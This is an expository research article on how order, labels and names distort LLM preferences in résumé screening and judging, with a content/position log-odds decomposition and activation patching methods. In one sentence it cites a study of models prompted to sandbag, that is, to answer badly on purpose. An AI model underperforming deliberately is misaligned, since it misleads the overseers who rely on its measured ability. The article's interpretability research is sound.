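# Causal interpretability and adversarial probing for tracing preference distortion in language models

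## Preference distortion and the parts of a language model

Large language models now make many comparisons that people used to make. Employers use them to screen applicants, and researchers use them to grade the output of other models. Suppose an employer shows a model two strong résumés for a nursing post and asks which candidate is better. The model picks the first. The employer then swaps the order of the résumés without changing their text and asks again. The model still picks the first candidate, who is now the other person. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) ran 192 such comparisons between high-quality résumés on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it chose the first candidate every time.

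A changed answer of this kind may be harmless if the model had no preference between the two candidates. *Preference distortion* occurs when order, or some other cue irrelevant to the candidates' merits, overrides a preference that the model otherwise shows. Yin and colleagues measured the effect by counting answers. In one sentence near the end of their paper, they suggested but did not try two families of methods that might explain the effect in terms of the model's internals. Causal interpretability involves changing internal parts of a running model to learn what each part contributes. Adversarial probing is a deliberate search for inputs or internal changes that make a preference, or an explanation of it, fail.

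The irrelevant cue can take several forms. *Positional bias* favours an option because it is first (primacy), last (recency) or in the middle (centrality) of the list. *Label bias* favours an option because of the symbol attached to it, such as the letter A, regardless of its position. *Identity bias* favours an option because of the gender, race, name or stated origin of the person behind it.

### Résumés, colours and names

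Yin and colleagues tested three small models released in 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini write résumés at four levels of quality for four occupations, removed the personal details and assigned the résumés to invented people with common white American names. In a second test, they asked which colour would be best for a child's room, again using four levels of quality, from pale blues down to near-blacks and hot pink. Within each level, they picked options that the model rated about equally, so their results apply to close choices and would overstate the effect when one option is clearly better.

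They showed every pair in both orders. A model that ignored order would choose the first option half the time.

| Material and quality | GPT-4o-mini: first option chosen | Claude 3 Haiku: first option chosen | Llama 3 8B: first option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Résumés, second level | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Résumés, third level | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Résumés, weakest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
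| Colours, best | 98% | 73% | 72% |
| Colours, second level | 89% | 15% | 86% |
| Colours, third level | 31% | 20% | 60% |
| Colours, worst | 21% | 15% | 16% |

All three models favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, but they switch at different quality levels. Of the figures in the table, only the 60% for Llama 3 8B could be due to chance. Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model compares each option with some implicit standard from its training data, and that the first option gains when it is above that standard and loses when it is below. They say they do not know how to extend this explanation to three options, where two of the models sometimes showed a centrality bias, favouring the middle option. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle one of three résumés in 82% to 92% of comparisons at every level but the best, where it chose the first in 90%. Claude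 3 Haiku chose the middle option in 69% of comparisons among its worst colours. Llama 3 8B did not show this bias.

Names also affected the models' choices, most strongly in Claude 3 Haiku. In 960 three-way comparisons involving 30 names, each name would have won 32 times by chance. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times, while GPT-4o-mini chose every name between 26 and 38 times. In two-way comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris, the male name it had chosen least, in 82 of 128 trials. The researchers had picked the names for these pairs at random before they analysed the three-way results, so the 128 trials are a real check on the first result. Both names are common, male and white-sounding, so neither race nor gender can account for the difference.

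Gender affected GPT-4o-mini's choices less than position did. In pairs of one man and one woman, the model chose the woman 54.8% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. It chose the candidate in the favoured position (the one chosen more often in same-gender pairs with résumés of the same quality) 92.8% of the time, a figure that fits the paper's tables for temperature 1. Measured by Cohen's *h*, which shows how far a proportion lies from an even split, the effect was 1.03 for position and 0.11 for gender. The gap was narrower in Llama 3 8B, at 0.46 for position and 0.22 for gender. With the best résumés, gender had the larger effect on Claude 3 Haiku, which chose women in 71% of pairs and the first candidate in 55%.

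These comparisons probably understate gender bias. With the weakest résumés, all three models almost always chose the second candidate. Because men and women were listed second equally often, the split between them was bound to be near 50/50, regardless of any gender bias. The bias was visible when position had less influence. With second-level résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose a woman listed first in 40.6% of trials and a man listed first in 6.2%.

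### Ties and distortions

A model's preference is distorted when it favours résumé A for its content but picks résumé B because B came first. The employer and candidate A are both worse off as a result. If the two résumés are equally good, a model that picks the first is only breaking a tie. The rejected candidate might object, but the employer still gets someone just as good.

At temperature 0 the two can look identical, since in both cases the model picks the option in the same position every time. Yin and colleagues therefore queried each pair 600 times with more randomness, half the time in each order, and counted how often each option won. A model without a preference should split its choices evenly (the next section gives the formal test). The split was uneven at the usual 5% threshold in eight of twelve colour pairs and five of twelve résumé pairs; a strict correction for running twelve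 tests in each set would leave five and four. Most of the preferences were slight, around 55 to 45, and the largest was 66 to 34, for Llama 3 8B on third-level résumés. So position overrode real preferences, but mostly weak ones. Yin and colleagues call a preference that order can reverse *fragile*, as opposed to *robust*.

Much apparent bias may come from not allowing the model to declare a tie. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank sets of four applications and told them that ties were allowed. When the four applications differed only in name, the models tied them every time. By contrast, the prompts in *Fragile Preferences* required models to choose one name or one colour.

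### Order and names in models of 2026

GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B were small for their time and are now several generations old. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour test on a larger 2025 model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and found the same switch. It chose the first-listed colour 91% of the time among the best colours and 2% among the worst. Order still affects choices in 2026 models, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, swapping the order of the qualities reversed the winner in 46.2% of the pairs that Claude Sonnet 5 decided and 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

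Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used 21 models to judge chatbot answers and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the small Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. A low score does not rule out strong order effects, because a preference for the first of two good answers can cancel out a preference for the second of two poor ones. In the table above, Llama 3 8B chose the first résumé 43% of the time on average, which is about 0.07 on this scale, although at each of the four levels at least 82% of its choices went to the same position.

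The effect of answer order depends on the task as much as on the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and reported 98.8% correct with the answers in their original order and 98.7% with them shuffled. These questions are easy for GPT-5, so order has little effect. Picking the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs is harder. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 was right in 85.0% of cases when the correct proof came first and in 69.7% when it came second. Here the model sometimes picks the worse option because of its position, though the benchmark measures correctness and not the model's own preference. The direction of the bias also varies. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 794 of its order-driven verdicts favored the second position and one favored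 the first, but Norman and colleagues found only a mild imbalance (0.041) when the same model compared chatbot answers.

Most order effects seem to occur in close choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds position bias mainly when the model values the options nearly equally. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), models chose among twenty options, and over 90% of the answers that changed with the order involved at least one of the three options that the model ranked highest when it judged each separately. This pattern is compatible with both tie-breaking and fragile preferences, which need different remedies.

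Several of these experiments cannot separate the effect of an option's position from that of its label. In Yazan's prompts, the first option was always labelled A, so a preference for the letter and a preference for the first position would give the same result. The 2025 colour prompts had no labels, so their order effects are purely positional. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the numbering of long lists and found that models still chose candidates near the front. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, moved the correct answer through all four positions and concluded that position mattered most and the label second. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured a related bias towards the word "yes" or the word "no", regardless of what the answer would mean. It was at most 6.6 percentage points when they asked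 ten frontier models moral questions without any pressure from the user.

The recent evidence on names is weaker and has changed direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed fourteen models one applicant at a time, so position could not affect the results, and varied only the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black ones. None of the later models significantly favoured white names. Several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found no demographic effect that survived statistical correction in hiring, lending or medical triage, while candidates listed first gained 0.11 of a rank. That order effect was about twice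 the largest demographic effect on the same ranking, but the two could be equal given their data. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another that detected no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

These audits grouped names by race, gender or caste, so they don't show whether current models still prefer one ordinary name to another, as Claude 3 Haiku did. An audit that shows the groups in only one order also can't separate bias toward a group from bias toward a position. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a model named Laya changed between 22% and 33% of its answers to questions about social groups when the two options were swapped, and 88% of those changes went from one named group to the other.

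### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models share one design, the *transformer*. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token in the prompt it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B). This running vector is the *residual stream*. It starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer of the model, of which Llama 3 8B has 32, then reads the vector and adds something to it, so that the final vector is a plain sum:

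$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{attention output} + \text{MLP output})$$

*Attention heads* carry information from one token position to another. At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including its own a weight $w_{ij}$, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds to the stream a weighted mixture of what it found, passed through a fixed matrix $M$ that training has set:

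$$\text{head output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} \, M x_j$$

(This leaves out a rescaling step.) The weights set how much the head copies from each position, and $M$ determines which information it copies. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on the first résumé and copy nothing from it that affects the answer.

The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *neurons*. Roughly, each neuron measures how well the vector at that position matches some pattern, and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the match. For example, a neuron might respond to mentions of famous universities.

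At the end of the prompt, the model converts the last position's final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. When the answer is a letter, the choice depends on the logits of "A" and "B", and when it is a name, it depends on the logits of the first tokens where the two names differ. The *logit difference* is one answer token's logit minus the other's, and it equals the logarithm of the odds between them. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split the logit difference into the direct contributions of individual heads and neurons, again apart from a rescaling.

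*Temperature* comes in only after this. The model divides the logits by the temperature $T$ before it turns them into probabilities, which for two possible answers gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two logits. A logit difference of 2 means that the model answers A 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and always at temperature 0. At temperature 0 only the sign of the difference counts, and this is how a strong pull towards the first place can completely hide a weak preference for one of the candidates.

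The logit difference is also more sensitive than a count of answers, because it can detect a bias too small to change the model's choice. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured primacy, the bias toward the first option, in Google's Gemma 4 using this logarithmic scale, whose unit is the nat. The bias favored the first option across the test conditions, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. If a model otherwise had no preference between two options, biases of those sizes would lead it to choose the first option about 54% and 71% of the time at temperature 1.

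### Observation and intervention

Swapping the order of two résumés is an intervention on the input, and it shows that order causes the model's choice to change. It does not show which attention heads and neurons mediate the effect. The obvious way to find them is to run the model on many pairs, record the activity of every component, and look for components whose activity correlates with choosing the first candidate.

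The résumé results show how this could mislead. Models tended to choose the first candidate when the résumés were strong and the second when they were weak. A neuron that responds to famous universities would therefore be more active when the model picks the first candidate than when it picks the second. It would predict the choice well even if it only registered quality and played no part in the order effect. A component in a late layer could predict the choice even better, because it carries the results of earlier layers. Attention weights can mislead in the same way, since they show how much a head attends to each position but not what information it copies. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, models kept choosing candidates near the front of the list while the spread of their attention over the list varied substantially from case to case.

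Researchers test a component's causal effect by intervening on it. They keep the prompt fixed, change the output of one head or neuron and measure how much the logit difference changes. In the notation of causal inference, observation estimates $P(\text{choice} \mid \text{activity} = v)$, the probability of a choice among the runs in which a component happened to have the value $v$. Intervention estimates $P(\text{choice} \mid do(\text{activity} = v))$, the probability when researchers set the component to $v$ and let the rest of the model respond. For the university neuron in this example, the first probability would vary strongly with $v$, but setting the neuron's value would leave the pull towards the first place unchanged. Researchers most often set a component's value by activation patching, which copies the value from another run.

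Suppose the logit difference in favour of the first candidate is 2, and it drops to 0.5 when researchers silence a particular head. The head matters to this answer, but its effect might depend on the content of the first résumé rather than its position. Researchers must test both résumé orders to distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a candidate. Interventions can also mislead, because other components may compensate for a silenced head and make it look unimportant, and an artificial value can push the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. These interventions require access to the model's internal values, and of the three models in the résumé experiments, only Llama 3 8B has published weights.

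## Measuring the distortion before looking inside

A researcher who silences an attention head needs to know which measurement should change. The logit difference on a single prompt is unsuitable because it mixes the effect of a résumé's content with the effect of its position in the list. Measuring the difference with the two options in each order separates these effects. It also shows whether the pair involves a distortion or only a tie that the model breaks by position.

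### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin and colleagues present each pair of options in both orders equally often and classify the pair by how often the model chooses option $a$ at two temperatures.

| Class | Share of choices for $a$ at temperature 0 | Share at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for $a$ | about 1 | above 0.5 |
| Fragile preference for $a$ | about 0.5 | above 0.5 |
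| Indifference | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the result at temperature 1 separates a fragile preference from indifference. Pairs that fit none of the three classes would count as inconsistent, but Yin and colleagues found no such pairs.

They explain with a small example why randomness helps. Suppose option $a$ is worth 5 to the model, option $b$ is worth 5.1, and first place adds 0.2. At temperature 0 there is no randomness, so whichever option comes first wins. Now add noise to the first option's value, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. Option $a$ wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and $b$ wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, the better option $b$ gets 62.5% of the choices, up from 50% at temperature 0.

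All twelve of their colour pairs looked like ties at temperature 0. At temperature 1, eight showed a significant hidden preference, but that count depends somewhat on the test. The published p-values for colours match one-sided tests, which are appropriate only if the researchers name the favoured colour in advance. Two-sided tests would leave seven pairs, or three instead of five with the strict correction. Those three have splits of 61 to 39 or wider, so it's hard to dismiss fragile preferences altogether, though how common they are is less certain.

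### The content term and the position term

Where researchers can read the logits, two runs of the model can replace hundreds of queries. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the first-listed option over the second. It has a part $c$ that follows the option (positive if the model favours $a$) and a part $p$ that follows the place (positive if the model favours the first). With $a$ first and then with $b$ first, the readings are

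$$L_1 = c + p, \qquad L_2 = -c + p,$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}.$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ have the same sign exactly when $|p|$ exceeds $|c|$, and at temperature 0 the model then picks the same position in both orders. If $c$ is not zero, the preference is fragile, and the distortion is that in one of the two orders the model picks the option it otherwise favours less. If $c$ is zero, position only breaks a tie. The preference is robust when $|c|$ is larger than $|p|$.

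Take $c = -0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, a slight preference for $b$ and a somewhat stronger bias towards the option listed first. Then $L_1 = 0.1$ and $L_2 = 0.3$, so each option wins at temperature 0 when it comes first. At temperature 1 the model chooses $a$ 52.5% of the time when $a$ comes first and 42.6% when it comes second. The average is 47.5%, which is below 50%, so the preference for $b$ is visible again.

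In general, the share of choices for $a$ over both orders at temperature 1 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(c+p) + \sigma(c-p)\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

and this is above one half whenever $c$ is positive, no matter how large $p$ is. So repeated sampling gets the direction of the preference right. It also follows that a model with fixed $c$ and $p$ can never produce an inconsistent pair.

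Sampling can badly understate the strength of the preference, though. For nearly equal options, a small change in $c$ moves the log-odds of the averaged share by only $1 - D^2$ times as much, where $D$ is the gap between the rates at which the model picks first and second place when the options are equally good. About 99% of the change remains at $p = 0.2$, but only 7% remains at $p = 4$. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings made by model judges, derives a factor of this form and shows that it can make a judge with a strong position bias look almost insensitive to quality. When the fitted model left position out, a judge's estimated sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4. With a position term, the estimate stayed at 1.

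The colour results contain an example. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time at temperature 1, and it chose whichever colour came first only 20% of the time. Together these figures imply that Pale Linen won about 34% of the time in first place and 94% in second. That puts $c$ at roughly 1.0 and $p$ at roughly −1.7. Without the pull towards second place, the model would choose Pale Linen about 74% of the time. (This is a rough estimate, since the 20% comes from only 100 queries.)

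The decomposition is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model in statistics, which gives every option a score and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between two scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a constant for position and a term for a judge's affinity for a particular model's writing. *DIAL* (2026) fits a separate position constant for each judge and uses $\sigma(c)$, not the averaged share, as the corrected preference. It also proves when such a fit is possible: the comparisons must link all the options to one another, and there must be no assignment of scores that can reproduce the position effect. For instance, if one group of options always came first, higher merit in that group and a bias towards first place would produce identical data.

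*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) fits a constant for the position effect, using the average probability that a judge gives to the first option, so each pair needs one query instead of two. This assumes that $p$ is about the same for every pair.

### What the two terms can hide

That assumption often fails. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, $p$ was positive for good options and negative for poor ones. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated comparisons from political science and found a lean of 3.6 percentage points towards the second statement in one study and almost none in another. Yet swapping the order changed nearly the same share of answers in both (8.8% and 8.5%). An earlier report had described the same model as leaning towards the first option. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts, and they chose the first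 text anywhere from 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the run. A single constant would fit few of the pairs in such data well, so a study of internal causes should measure $p$ for each pair.

A non-zero $p$ need not come from a separate mechanism that favours a place. Suppose, in line with the tentative explanation by Yin and colleagues, that the model measures each option against an implicit standard, giving values $u_a$ and $u_b$, and weights the first option's value by $w_1$ and the second's by $w_2$. Then

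$$c = \frac{(w_1 + w_2)(u_a - u_b)}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{(w_1 - w_2)(u_a + u_b)}{2}.$$

If $w_1$ is larger, $p$ is positive when both options are above the standard and negative when both are below it, which is the switch seen in the résumés and colours. The model would then contain only an uneven weighting of quality, with no "first place" signal to find, so a component that carries $p$ might look like an ordinary quality detector until a researcher varies quality and order together.

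The quantity $c$ includes everything that moves with the option, such as a candidate's name or how common the word for a colour is, so it is not a pure measure of merit either. It may not even reflect a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. The choices formed cycles more often than random noise around one ranking would produce, even within a fixed order and wording. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B (an open OpenAI model) chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. So a value of $c$ measured on one pair describes that pair, and adding up such values may not predict the model's choice on another.

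The method also requires a single-token answer. For longer answers, researchers can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens, but then the length and familiarity of the wording affect the result. Written reasoning causes a different problem, because the model has often committed to an answer before it gives one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank pairs of chatbot answers. The spread of its verdict probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. After reasoning, $L$ mostly reflects the conclusion already written, and the order effect may have entered many tokens earlier.

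### Do order effects express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, interpret order effects in nearly the opposite way. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, labelled A and B, and fitted a numerical utility to each outcome. In their view, a model that answers A in both orders has no preference between the two outcomes, and expresses this by always giving the same letter when the prompt doesn't allow a tie.

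Their main evidence is that averaging the two orders before fitting the utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better across a wide range of models. They also found that order effects were rarer in larger models, and that each model tended to favor the same position when it was uncertain between two options, A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

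The prediction result is good evidence that the order effect isn't part of what the model values, but much weaker evidence that the model is indifferent. Averaging cancels $p$ (approximately, if the average is of probabilities) whether $c$ is zero or just smaller than $p$, so predictions would improve in both cases. The car example has the same problem. If the pull towards A has a strength of 1 and $c$ rises steadily with the amount of money, GPT-4o would answer A whenever $c$ is between −1 and 1, though it would be indifferent only at the amount where $c$ is zero.

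Finer steps between $1,000 and $10,000 would help separate the two accounts. If a fixed answer expresses indifference, $c$ should stay near zero over a range of amounts, and $p$ should be large within that range and shrink outside it. If the preferences are fragile, $c$ should change steadily and cross zero once, while $p$ stays roughly constant. Answers at temperature 0 could look identical in both cases, so the test needs logits or repeated samples.

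Another way to test for indifference is to check whether the model's preferences in order-dependent pairs predict anything. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare chatbot answers for which a human preference was known, in both orders and with ties allowed. Taking the model's most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, with a tie counting as half right. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The two procedures give the same result wherever the orders agree, so the entire gain comes from pairs where the orders disagree. If all of those pairs had counted as ties under the first procedure, the averaged verdicts must have been right on at least 66% of them. This is hard to reconcile with indifference, at least for this small judge, though judging answers may differ from choosing between a car and some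 money.

Researchers can also give the model a neutral option. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked for their stated preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) responded to a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued some lives above others. GPT-4o again ranked lives by nationality on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but consistently rated them equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

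These results show that forced choices can create apparent preferences, which supports part of what Mazeika and colleagues say about order effects. But a declared tie doesn't prove that $c$ is zero. A model may lean slightly towards one option and still give "equal" as its best answer, particularly if its training discouraged ranking lives. A more informative test would be to force a choice on the pairs that a model declares tied and check whether $c$ keeps its sign when the wording changes.

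Cases of known indifference would provide a useful control, and the design of *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) could supply them. The prompt describes a user who, for example, prefers stable outcomes but is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model then reports the user's preference, makes a forced choice, or chooses with an "indifferent" option available. Only the instruction line and the menu differ between the three tasks. If order effects reflect indifference, they should be large in forced choices where the user is indifferent and mostly disappear where the user has a preference.

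I think this evidence suggests that tie-breaking and fragile preferences both occur, and that the broad claim that order effects represent indifference goes too far. Exact logits almost never give $c = 0$, so in practice the question is whether $c$ is large and stable enough to matter.

### Separating place from label

A *contrast pair* is two prompts that differ only in the factor under study. If A always stays on top, swapping the options labelled A and B doesn't quite produce one, because each option changes both its letter and its position. Mazeika and colleagues' prompts have the same problem as Yazan's, so their "always A" could be a preference for the letter, for first place, or for both. They also tried other labels, such as Red and Blue, and the fitted utilities hardly changed. This is reassuring about the utilities but doesn't show where the order effect came from.

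Four prompts solve the problem for two options. Let $\ell$ be the pull towards the letter A.

| Prompt, in order of appearance | Log-odds of the first option over the second | Value if $c = 0.3$, $p = 0.5$, $\ell = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: option $a$; B: option $b$ | $c + p + \ell$ | 1.5 |
| A: option $b$; B: option $a$ | $-c + p + \ell$ | 0.9 |
| B: option $a$; A: option $b$ | $c + p - \ell$ | 0.1 |
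| B: option $b$; A: option $a$ | $-c + p - \ell$ | −0.5 |

The average of all four values is $p$. Half the difference between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two is $\ell$. A researcher who ran only the top two prompts would report a position term of 1.2, more than half of which is due to the letter. Because there are four readings and only three unknowns, the researcher can also check that $c$ is the same under both labellings, as it is here. If it isn't, the terms interact and can't simply be added.

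Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, applied the same idea to six models from 2023 and six multiple-choice benchmarks. They reversed the labels while leaving the options in place, and separately moved the options together with their labels. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, moving the options changed more choices than relabelling them in 17 of 18 cases. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern. On one two-option benchmark, its 13-billion-parameter version changed 89% of its choices when the labels were reversed and 4% when the options moved with their labels, so it was mostly choosing by letter.

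Researchers still disagree about whether an option's label or its position usually has the larger effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work from 2024 in which the label mattered more, and another study in which a bias towards A across 43 models persisted when the option order was randomised. Randomising the order cannot separate the two effects if the letters stay fixed to the positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a study of models told to answer badly on purpose, acknowledges this limit in its own design, which rotated the answers under fixed letters. *Overwhelmed by Choice* avoids the problem for long lists by reversing the numbering, and found that the bias towards early positions grew with the number of options.

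Chawla and colleagues gave each item a random identifier and showed every pair in both orders under four wordings. The random identifiers keep a preference for a particular label from systematically favouring one item, which is enough for estimating $c$. Finding the components responsible for label bias requires the four-prompt version, because random labels turn the effect into noise.

### Swapping names and matching tokens

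Isolating the effect of the names requires a second swap. Suppose résumé X carries one name and résumé Y another. Averaging over both orders gives a content term $r + n$, where $r$ comes from the résumés and $n$ from the names. Exchanging the names gives $r - n$, so half the difference between the two terms is $n$. Running both orders for each name assignment again takes four prompts.

Yin and colleagues give an example of what happens without this separation. At temperature 0, a model might choose résumé X in both orders under one assignment of names and choose by position under the other. Résumé X then wins 75% of the time overall, which looks like a moderate preference but is a mixture of two clear-cut patterns. In the terms used here, the name raises $r + n$ above the position term, while $r - n$ remains below it.

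Their invented candidates also had addresses and email accounts, which could themselves affect the choice. So they ran additional comparisons that swapped the names and kept the other details fixed. An email address that contains the candidate's name must change with the name, or the prompt will contain two conflicting identities. The simplest solution is to leave such details out.

For work inside the model, the two prompts should also have the same number of tokens. Activation patching typically copies a value from, say, token 212 of one run to token 212 of another. If a name takes one token in the first prompt and three in the second, everything after it shifts by two, and the copied value lands on a different word. Names of equal token length avoid this. When two whole résumés swap places, they also need equal lengths, or the researcher has to match tokens by role, such as the last token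 of each résumé. The researcher can instead pad the shorter résumé, but then has to remeasure $c$ and $p$ because padding can affect the answer.

The comparison is also simplest when the two candidates' names start with different tokens, unlike Emily Smith and Emily Jones, because the logits for the first token are then enough to compare them.

### Choosing a sample and a test

Even a large sample can miss a weak preference. In the worked example with $c = -0.1$, the split was 47.5 to 52.5. Detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance threshold takes about 3,200 queries. With the 600 queries that Yin and colleagues used for each pair, the split has to be about 56 to 44 to be detected as reliably. There may therefore have been slight preferences in some of the pairs they could not distinguish from indifference.

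A better test would recover some of these. Yin and colleagues pooled the two orders and tested whether each option won half the time. A model with no preference should also choose the first option at the same rate in both orders, and comparing those two rates is a much more sensitive test when position has a strong effect. When GPT-4o-mini chose between its best colours, it picked the first one 98% of the time, and the colours split 53 to 47, which was not significant in the pooled test. If the first-place rate stayed near 98% over all 600 queries, chance would typically shift a colour's total by only three or four choices, but the leading colour won at least 15 more than half. This pair probably involved a fragile preference too, so eight of twelve could be an undercount.

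Even with exact logits, which remove sampling noise, a result from one pair of nursing résumés describes only that pair. A claim about nursing résumés in general needs many pairs, and the statistical test should treat the pair, not the individual query, as its unit. The claim also needs several wordings of the question, because if $c$ changes sign when "stronger candidate" becomes "better candidate", there is hardly a preference to distort. Models accessed over the internet may also vary between runs. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that GPT-3.5, judging the same film summaries twice in one day, chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

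Many evaluations discard the pairs on which the two orders disagree. This is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but here those pairs are the cases of interest. Discarding them can also change the results. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided about 42% of the items, and leaving them out moved the measured preference for a text source by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

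The pairs for an internal study should instead include all three classes, with robust preferences and near-ties as controls for the fragile ones. They should also include both good and poor options, so that $p$ takes both signs and a component that responds only to quality isn't mistaken for one that responds to place. If researchers pick the most distorted pairs from a large pool (or search for them automatically), they need to measure the effect again on fresh samples or new wordings, because some of those pairs will have looked extreme by chance. Setting aside part of the pool before patching also lets them test an explanation found on one set of pairs against another set.

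## Locating the responsible components by patching

The position term $p$ describes the output of the whole model, and many heads and neurons may contribute to it. Researchers estimate each one's contribution with a method from medical statistics called causal mediation analysis. For example, a drug can affect a disease directly, but it can also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Aspirin is then a *mediator* of the drug's effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They changed a word in the prompt, which corresponds to giving the drug, and treated single neurons and attention heads as possible mediators.

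### Total, direct and indirect effects

Their worked example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The *total effect* is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

Now take one neuron as the mediator, and let $y(\text{word}, z)$ be the ratio when the prompt contains a given word and the neuron has the value $z$. The other two effects are

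$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1.$$

To measure the *direct effect*, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" but holds the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt. To measure the *indirect effect*, the researcher keeps "nurse" but gives the neuron the value it would have had with "man". A neuron with an indirect effect near 92.6 could produce almost the whole change by itself. The two effects need not add up to the total because the model is not linear, though they nearly did in this study of gender bias.

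Ratios are awkward for dividing an effect among components. The logarithm of the ratio rises from about −2.0 to 2.6 when "man" replaces "nurse". A neuron that moved the logarithm halfway would have an indirect effect of only 8.7, less than a tenth of the total effect of 92.6. Differences in log-odds avoid this problem and fit the terms $c$ and $p$, which are also log-odds.

### Patching an order-swapped pair

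Activation patching measures the indirect effect of one component at a time. To apply it to position bias, we can give the model two prompts that contain the same résumés in opposite orders and have it answer with the name of the better candidate. The log-odds of candidate $a$ over candidate $b$ are $c + p$ when $a$ comes first and $c - p$ when $b$ does, where $c$ is the effect of content and $p$ is the effect of position. Swapping the order therefore cancels $c$ and changes the log-odds by $2p$.

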